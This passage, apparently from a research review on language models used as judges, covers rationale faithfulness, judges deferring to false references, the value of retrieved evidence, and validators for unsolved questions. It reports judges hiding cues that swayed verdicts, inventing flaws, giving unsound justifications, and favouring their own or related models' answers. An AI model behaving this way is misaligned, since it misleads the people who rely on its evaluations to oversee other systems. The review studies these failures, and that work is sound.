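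Naming the four criteria without locking any evidence did not give the same protection. With that prompt, the judges called most pairs a tie when the labels were hidden, but with the "true" labels Mistral chose the first summary 920 times and the second 4 times. In another test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The share of verdicts favouring the padded summary rose by 4–11 points with the direct prompt, 9–14 with the criteria prompt and at most 2 with locked evidence. Of the explanations written with the criteria prompt, 48–70% used wording that matched the padding, such as praise for detail, compared with 15–26% with locked evidence.

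It isn't clear which part of the remedy helped. The direct and criteria prompts both asked for the verdict before the explanation, while the remedy put the evidence first, split the task into steps and forbade new evidence. Stability is also easy to achieve on pairs that deserve a tie, since a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly stable. The tie counts therefore don't measure how well the remedy picks the better summary when there is one.

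The study covers only summaries and reports no confidence intervals. Its measures of the explanations are weaker than its counts of verdicts. It reports that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. By the paper's formula, the paired explanations would need a cosine similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6, close to opposite in meaning, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts.

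### False statements in rationales

The experiments with labels show what rationales omit, but evidence on false content in rationales is less systematic. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found reports of judges misdescribing the answers they were grading, inventing flaws and changing the task. In one case, a judge based on GPT-4o altered a matching problem from a benchmark on clinical trial design instead of grading the answer to the original problem. The review does not estimate how often these errors occur.

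A false statement in a judge's rationale can also cause the wrong verdict. In Krumdick and colleagues' finance experiment, judges accepted some wrong answers after incorrectly stating that those answers agreed with the reference. Such a rationale is fabricated because it contains a false statement, but it may still be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the judge reached the wrong verdict.

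False or unsound reasons can accompany correct verdicts too. *R-Align* (2026) tested two models on three benchmarks, where they wrote a justification and chose the better of two responses. RRM-32B, a model built for judging, made the right choice with an unsound justification 37–62% of the time, and Qwen3-14B did so 20–40% of the time. However, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, decided which justifications were sound by comparing them with reference judgments. It could have made mistakes or marked down valid reasons that the reference did not contain.

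*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compared judges' reasons with reasons written by people. Even the strongest models' reasons were less than 40% consistent with the human ones. The inconsistent reasons weren't necessarily false, since two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons. But we learn little about a judge's reasons by checking its verdicts against human verdicts.

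### When the reasons are true but don't settle the score

A mock Thai bar exam shows that a rationale can be accurate and still give little support for the score. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 essay answers. All had the question, the official answer and the Bar Council's grading rules.

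Part of one question was whether one company could demand payment for refrigerators from another. A candidate reached the right conclusion but did not cite Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, a good-faith exception that is decisive in the official answer. The examiners gave the candidate's answer 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro each gave it 5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 6.

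All three judges correctly named the missing section, so they did not fabricate this part of their justifications. The examiners and judges disagreed about how much the omission mattered. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion earns 0–1 if the reasoning is unusable, 5–6 if it is acceptable and 7–8 if it is good, but the rules don't specify which category applies when a decisive section is missing. The strict examiner chose "unusable", the other two examiners chose "good" and the judges chose "acceptable". A judge could identify the omission and still give any of these scores.

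Agreement among judges can make such a choice look settled. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which can be read like κ. Over all 15 answers, α was 0.77 for these three judges and 0.36 for the examiners. Three answers with the same omission caused most of the difference. Without them, α was 0.79 for the judges and 0.73 for the examiners. On those three answers, 22 of the 26 judges gave average scores of 5 or more, while the strict examiner gave 1, 1 and 2.

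Two weaker judges show a clearer mismatch between reasons and scores. GPT-5.4 Mini consistently noted that the reasoning in these three answers was wrong or incomplete, then gave them 7.5 to 8, the range for a correct conclusion with good reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote coherent legal analyses of all 15 answers but used only two scores, 3.5 and 7.5, so its scores could not reflect any finer distinctions in its analyses.

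### Is a rationale unfaithful if it leaves out a cue?

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every omission as unfaithfulness. A short text can't record everything that influenced a model, so a rationale may be incomplete but accurate in what it includes. They first reproduced the usual finding that models often don't mention a hint that changed their answer. When a hint changed a small model's answer, the written reasoning left it out in at least 80% of cases. They then looked for signs that the reasoning still mattered.

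Their main evidence is the counterpart of the direct effect. This time they left the hint out of the question and replaced the original reasoning with reasoning the model had written under the hint's influence:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given no hint and the hinted reasoning) − P(hinted answer, given no hint and the original reasoning)

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. So the reasoning influenced the answer rather than only justifying one the model had already chosen.

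The researchers also sampled each model's reasoning many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the hint was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two small models. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, more attempts barely raised this chance for the small models. They conclude that, with the professor hint, much of the reasoning that seems unfaithful is incomplete rather than unfaithful.

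As the objection says, an omission does not prove that the reasoning had no effect, but reasoning can affect an answer and still mislead the reader. Suppose a judge reads that an expert wrote an answer and therefore produces arguments in its favour. Those arguments may raise the chance that the judge accepts the answer, which would count as an indirect effect. A reader would see the arguments but not what prompted them.

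The repeated samples are also less reassuring than they sound, because users normally read only one rationale. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it, but a single rationale would omit it 87% of the time.

Another problem is that the LLM judge used to detect mentions of the hint in the reasoning was unreliable. It agreed with the researchers' labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated some of their tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held, but the repeated-sampling results still depend on this judge.

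In the two studies by Marioriyad and colleagues, the judges gave the verdict before the rationale, so the rationale could not have influenced the verdict and the evidence from indirect effects does not apply. The argument from incompleteness still applies, because the prompt asked for a brief explanation of why one response was better, and a judge could reasonably take that as a request to discuss the response and not its label. Whether the omission makes the rationale unfaithful or incomplete, someone relying on the rationale cannot tell from it whether the label decided the verdict.

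### Are rationales worse on unfamiliar questions?

None of the studies with labels varied how familiar the questions were. Judges mentioned the labels less often on stories than on factual explanations, but choosing the better story is a matter of taste, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when a judge lacks knowledge. *R-Align* and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* assessed the rationales themselves, but did not compare questions the judge could answer with questions it could not.

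Little work seems to have examined whether judges fabricate rationales on unfamiliar questions, apart from human ratings of how validators reason about questions with no known answer. The nearest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who found mistakes in judges' own solutions when the judges rejected correct answers to hard problems. Those problems were not necessarily unfamiliar, so the link between unfamiliar questions and fabricated rationales is mostly inferred.

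A judge that explains why a wrong answer is correct will usually have to say something false. When GPT-4o judged pairs of answers in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, it chose the wrong one about three times as often on questions it had missed as on those it had answered correctly. For that reason alone, its rationales probably contained more false statements on the missed questions.

Less is known about the reasons a judge gives when it reaches the right verdict without knowing the answer. The prompt still requires a reason, and the judge may not have a good one. It might invent a flaw in the rejected answer or cite something true but irrelevant, such as clearer writing.

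To find out, experts could check each statement in the rationales that accompany a judge's correct verdicts. If false statements were still more common on questions the judge had answered wrongly itself, its lack of knowledge would be affecting its rationales as well as its verdicts. Giving the judge a correct reference answer to each of those questions would help to show whether missing knowledge was the cause, because if it was, the judge should make fewer false statements.

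## What must a judge be shown to catch wrong answers?

A judge can catch a wrong answer only if the error is visible in the material it is given or conflicts with something it learned in training. A correct reference answer usually helps most when a question has one right answer, but it can mislead the judge when many answers are acceptable. Retrieved passages help only if they contain the information needed to settle the question.

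### Errors that do not show in the answer

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a study by three researchers at the company Hosho, gives an example. A user asked how much it costs, on average, to build a second floor onto a house. The answering system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. But one passage gave a range of $100–300 per square foot, possibly up to $400–500, so human annotators marked the reply as wrong. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it caught the mistake and pointed to the price range.

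If the passages had not mentioned prices, the same reply would have been correct. A judge that sees only the reply has the same input in both cases, so it can't reliably give different verdicts.

More generally, call the source material w, the answer y and the part of the source that the judge sees h(w). Let a(y, w) stand for whether y is acceptable given w. A judge that relies only on what it sees can be right in every case only if, for every answer y,

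h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′)

Two sources that look the same to the judge must always require the same verdict. The second-floor example breaks this condition because the judge saw no part of the source. The data-processing inequality in information theory is a general version of this limit. It holds that processing a signal can't add information about where the signal came from. A more capable judge can make better use of its input, but it can't recover information that the input lacks.

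The judge's own knowledge can fill some of the gap. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge without a reference as one that works out its own answer and accepts only candidates that match it. Suppose such a judge finds the right answer with probability p and, when it is wrong, makes the same mistake as a wrong candidate with probability q. Then

share of right answers accepted = p

share of wrong answers accepted = (1 − p) × q

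On four-option questions, q is 1/3 if the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. A judge that gets 70% of the questions right then accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A judge that gets 25% right, no better than guessing, accepts 25% of both, so its verdicts don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Under this model, a judge that knows very little should reject most answers. Many judges don't, which suggests they also accept answers they could not have worked out themselves.

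### A test with computed answers

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, provide the most complete comparison of what judges can do with different evidence. They computed the answers to 755 questions from a database of 45,441 measurements of perovskite solar cells. Some questions ask for the highest efficiency reported in a named paper. Others ask for the median efficiency of a class of cells or the number of papers that combine two materials, or ask which of two materials performs better and by how much.

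Six systems, all using the model Qwen3-14B, answered every question, giving 4,530 answers. One answered from memory, four retrieved passages from papers in different ways, and one retrieved passages and could also query the database. Overall, 20.4% of the answers were right. Accuracy ranged from 4.2% for the system that used only memory to 52.6% for the one with database access.

Three judges graded all the answers under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the question and the answer. In the second, they also saw up to eight retrieved passages and, for database answers, the queries and their results. In the third, they saw the computed answer instead, with a rule for how close a number had to be.

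| Judge | Evidence shown | κ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Reported accuracy (true figure 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
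| Qwen3-14B | Reference | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |

Judges A and B in the earlier discussion of sensitivity and criterion are Qwen3-8B and Claude Opus 5.5, both judging without evidence. Opus was too strict, but the accuracy it reported, 23.0%, looks close to the truth because its errors partly offset each other. The wrong answers it accepted added about 8.8 points to the score, and the right answers it rejected removed about 6.3.

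This balance did not hold for the system with database access. Without evidence, Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6–11% for the systems that retrieved only text. It scored the system at 66.4% instead of 52.6%. A likely reason is that a faulty query can still produce a precise and plausible number. When Opus saw the queries, it caught some that computed a mean instead of a median and others that mixed two types of cell. It still accepted 26.0% of the wrong database answers, compared with 0.8% when it had the reference.

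Without evidence, the two small judges ranked the worst system first. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of the wrong answers that this system had written from memory, and Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9%. Shared mistakes may have contributed, since Qwen3-14B wrote all the answers and Qwen3-8B belongs to the same family. But Qwen3-14B can't have accepted only answers it would have given itself, because it accepted 59% of the right answers as a judge and answered only 4.2% of the questions correctly from memory.

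Besides the missing number, the reference included the rule for how close an answer had to be, and it settled ambiguities such as whether measurements under indoor light count. Some of the gain may therefore come from a clearer grading standard. The near-perfect κ of 0.982 shows only that Opus can compare an answer with a known result.

The computed answers depend on the database's quality, and a language model extracted the records for papers from 2022 onwards. Han and colleagues found 13 suspect records in the older, human-curated part, and these records affected six answers. Leaving out those six questions changed κ by at most 0.005.

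### Why the passages helped Opus so little

Only 200 of the 755 questions are about a single named paper. The rest are about figures that summarise many papers, and eight passages of about 300 words each can't cover those papers. *Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026), an earlier paper on the same questions, reports that the passages covered less than 5% of the papers needed for lists, maximum values and counts. The systems that relied on passages got none of those questions right.

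A judge with the same few passages can check whether an answer agrees with them, but not whether they are typical. Suppose the median efficiency of a class of cells is 17%, but the retrieved passages mostly describe record-setting cells with efficiencies near 20%. The passages would then support a wrong answer of 20% and seem to contradict the correct answer of 17%.

Passages were not enough for questions about a single paper either. Opus accepted 35.0% of the wrong answers to these questions when shown no evidence and 30.0% when shown passages. A paper may report dozens of cells, including unoptimised ones made for comparison, so a judge that sees an efficiency of 16.5% in a passage can't tell whether the paper reports a higher one elsewhere.

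Opus did worst on comparisons between materials and on trends over time, where its κ was at most 0.09 without a reference, compared with 0.90 and 0.92 with one. Right answers to these questions were rare, which lowers κ, but that can't fully explain the drop. With Opus's overall error rates, κ would still be about 0.40 if only 8% of the answers were right.

The passages helped the small judges more, although Qwen3-8B mostly became stricter. Its sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.56 to 0.79, while its criterion (c) moved from −0.48, which favours accepting answers, to +0.26, which favours rejecting them. Opus's d′ barely changed, from 1.73 to 1.78.

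The study can't show whether judges did worse on newer research, because it combines their results on 371 questions about papers up to 2021 and 384 about papers from 2022 to 2026. Separating the results might reveal little about the effect of familiarity, at least for Qwen3-14B, because in the earlier paper that model answered only 1.6% of the older questions and 6.5% of the newer ones correctly from memory.

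### A stronger judge or better evidence?

In the perovskite study, the small Qwen3-8B with a reference had a higher κ (0.621) than the much stronger Opus without one (0.557), because it rejected far fewer right answers. However, it also accepted more wrong answers, 17.0% against 11.1% for Opus. Someone who mainly wants to keep wrong answers out would have done better with Opus, even without a reference, and much better with Opus and a reference.

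*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* more directly compares using a stronger judge with showing the judge the source document. Three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, checked 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Balanced accuracy was 0.565–0.587 without the document and 0.775–0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the document scored about 0.19 higher than the best judge without it. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini but scored only 0.012 higher without the document.

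Ability can still help a judge that lacks evidence. It matters far more when the judge can work out the answer itself, as the wide gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o on *JudgeBench* showed. In this test, the labels depend on the document, and a claim can be true but unsupported, so even a judge with excellent general knowledge would struggle without the document.

Gemini made both kinds of error less often when it was shown the document. The share of supported claims it wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 15%. Together with its balanced accuracy, this implies that the share of unsupported claims it accepted fell from about 42% to 26%.

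In another of the study's tests, judges without the source were far too strict. They flagged 73–80% of the text in answers that contained no errors, compared with 25–57% when they had the source. The judges had a list of error types to look for, which may have encouraged them to flag correct text.

Even the right source doesn't always help much. It raised Gemini's balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on replies in dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. The wrong source can make a judge less accurate. When Gemini saw passages retrieved for a different question, it reported 20.9 false errors per correct answer, compared with 12.4 with no passages and 7.5 with the right ones.

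A poorly informed judge can also make answers worse if a system acts on its reports. The researchers had two models answer prompts with requirements that a program could check, such as a maximum length. The first answers met 84% of the requirements. After the models revised their answers using reports from a judge that had not seen the prompt, the answers met only 70%. Revisions based on reports from a judge that had seen the prompt met 88%, but the models reached 87% when the researchers simply told them to revise.

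The researchers also ran a more realistic test than hiding the whole prompt. They showed the judge what the user wanted but hid the specific requirements, as can happen when a developer puts them in separate instructions. Acting on that judge's reports still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points.

### When a reference is one good answer among many

The same study shows why a reference can't always replace the source. On single-answer questions, the reference helped more than the source, but partly because the judge could match the answer's text to it. The difference was small on wrong answers, where matching text gives no such advantage. The judge caught 88% of them with the reference and 85% with the source.

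The result was different for news summaries. Gemini checked individual sentences when given no evidence, the original article, a good summary written by a person, or both the article and the summary.

| Evidence shown | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 80% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

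Showing the judge the reference along with the article removed most of the benefit of showing it the article alone. The judge found more of the errors (93% instead of 84%), but it also flagged more than twice as many correct sentences. It apparently treated many faithful sentences as errors because their content was missing from the reference, even though it could check them against the article. This result comes from one judge and one set of summaries, but two further runs gave nearly the same balanced accuracies.

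### When a reference contradicts what the judge believes

A judge given a reference may still rely on what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with false ones in four sets of factual questions. They told 13 judges to grade answers only by whether they agreed with the reference, so an answer that repeated the false reference counted as correct and the true answer as wrong.

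The largest losses came on SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, when the researchers chose the false reference at random from answers of the same type. The table shows results for four judges. A judge that always followed the reference would score 100% in the first three columns and 0% in the last.

| Judge | Accuracy with the true reference | Accuracy with a false reference | False answers accepted when they match the false reference | True answers accepted although they contradict it |
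|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

The Llama and Qwen judges often accepted the true answer even though it contradicted the reference. GPT-4o rejected most answers of both kinds, true and reference-matching, as if it accepted only answers that agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge. GPT-5 almost always followed the reference and lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets.

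Three further results suggest that the judges' own beliefs caused the failures:

- When the replacement reference was the answer that the judge itself had given, almost all of the loss disappeared.
- The loss was larger when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one.
- The loss was smaller on questions about fast-changing facts, where a judge may hold weaker beliefs.

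Prompting helped only partly. Instructing GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but instructing it to reason first raised the loss to 66.2. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the false reference was the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the answer should be Shere Khan and rejected an answer that matched the reference.

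That counts as a failure in this experiment, but a developer might want a judge that detects such an absurd reference. Real mistakes in references are likely to be less obvious. When Lee and colleagues used plausible false references instead, GPT-4o lost 8.4 to 22.0 points across the four question sets, and GPT-5 lost at most 1.3.

A judge that follows a wrong reference solution can grade less accurately than one given no solution. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark answers to 1,151 physics questions with no solution, the correct solution or a false one. They made the false solutions by changes such as flipping a sign or doubling a number. GPT-5.2's marks differed from the human marks by an average of 13.1% of the available marks without a solution, 8.3% with the correct one and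 38.1% with the false one. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.0%, 6.5% and 24.9%. Many of the largest errors came from giving almost no marks to correct answers because they contradicted the false solution.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar deference in judges that check tool calls, the instructions an AI agent sends to other software. These judges decide whether a value in the instruction, such as the ID of a rental car, is correct. The researchers changed a correct value in the reference to a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. On two of three benchmarks, acceptance of correct values then fell by 15 to 57 points, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points.

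The strength of the judge's belief may explain much of the difference between these studies. A model can't have learned the ID of a particular rental car, but it probably knows who Mowgli's enemy is. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) similarly found that models answering questions usually adopted an answer from a document that contradicted their own knowledge, but resisted openly counterfactual claims. The model matters too, since GPT-5 followed even absurd references that GPT-4o rejected. The studies used different tasks and prompts, so comparing them can't separate these influences.

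Such conflicts may be uncommon in ordinary grading. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had reached with a reference answer and found one error. The judge had ignored the reference and accepted an answer that was reasonable under another reading of the ambiguous question. But when a judge follows the reference, its grades are limited by the reference's quality. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, judges graded worse with a subtly wrong reference than with none.

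### Choosing the right grounding

For a question with one definite answer, the judge needs a checked reference and a rule for what counts as a match. If the reference might omit acceptable answers, independent facts can help. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* examined 26 answers that human annotators considered correct but reference-based labels marked wrong. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29–0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65–0.78. Across 624 answers, grading by reference wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, so matches were much more trustworthy than mismatches. A practical approach is therefore to accept answers that match the reference and check the others against a source.

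To check whether an answer agrees with a particular document, a judge needs at least the relevant part of that document. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when given the whole source. It raised slightly more false alarms with only the three sentences. Asking the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each error reduced false alarms by about 14%, with almost no loss in the errors found.

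Sometimes the evidence exists but is hard to find in a long record. Ma and colleagues had a separate model read the full record and write down the expected value and its source, without seeing the candidate answer. On a benchmark with long records, giving a Qwen3.8-27B judge this reference raised its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.95. Giving the judge the full record instead raised it to 0.85, or to 0.90 if the judge also reasoned at length. A reference produced this way can be wrong, and the judges would probably follow it.

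Questions about totals, medians or trends need a calculation over the full data. In the perovskite study, showing Opus the database queries helped it find some mistakes, but it still missed a quarter of the wrong answers. Showing the judge a separately computed answer is safer, as long as that calculation doesn't repeat the mistake. For arithmetic and code, the judge can sometimes run the check itself. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a judge that first decides whether a text needs a web search, a code run or a mathematical check.

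To judge open-ended work, a model needs clear requirements and the source, if there is one. Showing it a single model answer can make it penalise legitimate alternatives. Even detailed guidance may not help if experts apply it differently. Yeadon and colleagues had models mark 55 scripts of short physics essays, with and without the guidance that human markers used. The guidance did not bring the models' ranking closer to the human ranking. The human markers barely agreed with each other, with an average rank correlation of 0.054, so there was no stable ranking for the models to match.

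## Can judges screen answers to questions that nobody has answered?

Judges can filter out many wrong answers to unsolved questions, but in the main test so far, most of the passing answers that experts checked were still wrong. Unsolved questions have no reference answer, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge or some other kind of check. A judge used this way, or a series of judge calls combined into one verdict, is called a validator.

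### When is checking easier than solving?

People use validators in the hope that recognising a right answer is easier than finding one, and sometimes it is far easier. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Since 2005, the smallest size that nobody had constructed had been 668 rows. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in August 2026 three researchers announced one of that size, which they had found with help from Claude. A computer can quickly confirm it by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, and the check doesn't depend on how the researchers found it. Running a program on test cases is a similar check, but it covers only those cases.

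Other questions have no such shortcut. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 unsolved questions, one of which asks for the first overland road from Sweden to Finland. Confirming that a proposed road was the first means ruling out every earlier one, which is most of the research needed to answer the question, though it may be easy to confirm that the road existed. Another asks for the title of a half-remembered science fiction story. Anyone who has the story can check a suggested title by reading it, but a judge without the text can't.

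Long proofs fall in between, because a reader can check each step but can easily miss one bad step among hundreds. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an attempt at ten research-level problems and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to Liu, about five of the ten solutions were still considered correct after that review.

### How the UQ validators work

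Nie and colleagues started from about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept popular questions that were at least two years old and had no answers, then used language models and human reviewers to remove vague or easy ones. About 70% of the final 500 come from sites for mathematics and theoretical computer science. Some may have gone unanswered only because few people tried. During the project, the researchers solved one and a Stack Exchange user solved another.

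The unsolved questions have no known answers, so the researchers counted the validators' mistakes on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that experts wrote along with the answers. Five models answered 100 questions each, and the validators judged their answers without seeing the correct ones.

The simplest validator was a plain prompt asking whether the answer was correct. The main pipeline had three stages:

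1. The model reads the answer, infers what question it responds to and compares that with the real question. This can catch a sensible answer to the wrong question.
2. It looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is accurate and complete.

The model runs each check three times and rejects the answer after a single failure. In the strictest version, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each run the pipeline, and both must accept the answer.

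### Results on questions with hidden answers

The published percentages are enough to recover the counts. With the plain prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 90.77% of the right answers, which is 59 out of 65. Its precision was 13.26%, so it accepted 445 answers in total, of which 386 were wrong. It rejected the remaining 49 wrong answers, and (59 + 49)/500 gives the published accuracy of 21.6%. The table includes counts for other validators, calculated the same way. The o3 rows leave out between one and four answers.

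| Validator | Right answers accepted (of 65) | Wrong answers accepted (of 435) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain prompt | 59 | 386 | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| o3-mini, plain prompt | 63 | 378 | 14.3% | 24.0% |
| o3-mini, pipeline | 61 | 324 | 15.8% | 34.4% |
| o3, plain prompt | 51 | 195 | 20.7% | 58.1% |
| o3, pipeline | 22 | 49 | 31.0% | 81.7% |
| o3, pipeline with five repeats | 16 | 45 | 26.2% | 81.5% |
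| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pipeline | 16 | 24 | 40.0% | 85.4% |
| Rejecting everything | 0 | 0 | – | 87.0% |

Claude with the plain prompt accepted 89% of the wrong answers. The two-model pipeline accepted only 6% of them, but it also rejected 49 of the 65 right answers, and most of the answers it accepted were wrong. Because so few answers were right, rejecting every answer would have been more accurate than any validator in the study.

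The same problem affects the paper's evidence that checking is easier than solving. In a separate comparison, o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly but reached 65% accuracy when it judged other models' answers. These figures are not comparable, because a judge that tossed a coin would score 50% and one that rejected every answer would score about 80%. The acceptance rates are better evidence. With the plain prompt, o3 accepted 78% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, so it could partly tell them apart even though it could answer few of the questions itself.

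### Why stricter checking costs right answers

The pipeline made o3 stricter, but apparently no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its criterion (c), which is higher for a stricter judge, rose from −0.33 with the plain prompt to +0.81 with the pipeline. Its sensitivity (d′) went from 0.92 to 0.81, a difference that could easily be chance with only 65 right answers.

Requiring every check to pass has this effect because even a right answer sometimes fails a check. Suppose each check wrongly fails a right answer 5% of the time, at random. The answer then has a 63% chance of passing all nine checks (0.95⁹) and a 46% chance of passing fifteen. A wrong answer that matches the model's mistaken belief may pass every time, because the model can make the same mistake in each check. When the repeats increased from three to five, the pipeline accepted six fewer right answers and only four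 fewer wrong ones, which fits this explanation, but the counts are too small to confirm it.

Adding a second model seems to help more than repeating the checks with one. Another of the study's validators accepted an answer only if o3 judged it correct all three times. It accepted 16 right answers, the same number as the two-model pipeline, but it also accepted 39 wrong ones, compared with the pipeline's 24.

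### Why the model rankings were unstable

Six validators each ranked the five answering models, and four of the five came first at least once. Gemini overrated its own answers, OpenAI's models overrated each other's, and Claude overrated all the models' answers. A validator that favours some models can give equally accurate ones different scores. This matters most when nearly all the answers are wrong, as they were here.

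Only the o3 pipeline reproduced the true ranking. It also accepted 14% of all answers, close to the 13% that were right, but only because the 49 wrong answers it accepted roughly offset the 42 right answers it rejected. If the questions had been unsolved, nobody could have known which of the six rankings to trust.

### Results on the unsolved questions

Nie and colleagues then ran the o3 pipeline on eight models' answers to the 500 unsolved questions. The pipeline accepted o3-pro's answers to 75 questions, the most of any model, and none of GPT-4o's. It accepted at least one answer to 144 of the questions. By September 2025, experts and some of the original askers had checked answers to 91 of these questions and found a correct answer to 10, six of them in mathematics.

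The true share is uncertain because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than right, which skews the checked answers towards wrong ones. The share would be 7% if none of the other 53 questions had a correct answer, and 44% if all of them did.

Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist. The validator used reasoning models instead of ones built for web research, so it was poorly equipped to look the references up. More rounds of the same checks would probably not fix this.

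The pipeline accepted 193 of the 4,000 answers to these questions. That is less than 5%, compared with 11% of the wrong answers to the exam questions. Some of the models that wrote the answers were different, but the gap suggests that error rates measured on exam questions do not transfer exactly to unsolved ones.

### Were the validators' reasons sound?

For 25 of the unsolved questions, reviewers graded answers from four models and rated whether the validator's reasoning was logically valid. The validator rejected every answer from o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the reviewers agreed with all 75 verdicts. They rated its reasoning as sound in 96%, 96% and 100% of cases, respectively. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the validator accepted three answers, of which the reviewers considered one correct, and the share of sound reasoning fell to 76%. The validator agreed with the reviewers on 92% of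 Gemini's answers, but κ was only 0.47.

If each rating was either "sound" or "unsound", the reasoning was unsound for 6 of Gemini's 25 answers, but only 2 of the verdicts were wrong, so at least 4 correct verdicts came with unsound reasons. The sample is small, and reviewers without a known answer to check against may themselves have found some bad arguments convincing. The ratings also can't show whether the reasons determined the verdicts.

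### Newer models and validators

These results come from 2025 models, and current models answer much harder questions. Accepted answers would be more trustworthy simply because more of the answers being judged would be right. If half of them were right and the o3 pipeline still accepted 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones, 75% of the accepted answers would be right instead of 31%. However, Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' wrong answers are harder to catch, so these acceptance rates would probably change.

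OSVerify, a system for checking mathematical proofs, uses one component to propose possible errors and another to test whether each is real. A proposed error counts against the proof only after the second component confirms it. The first component breaks the proof into smaller parts to find more possible errors, and the second can examine the same one up to 30 times (*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, 2026).

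Liu reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex found no error in a number theory paper over 12 rounds of review, while OSVerify found one using an older OpenAI model. OSVerify also found mistakes in every paper in a set of 11 OpenAI preprints. These are selected cases, and Liu counts OSVerify among "our systems". A mistake also may not invalidate a paper's main result. Still, the number theory case shows that leading 2026 models can miss an error over several rounds of review that a more structured search finds.

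### Judging a solution by what it helps to solve

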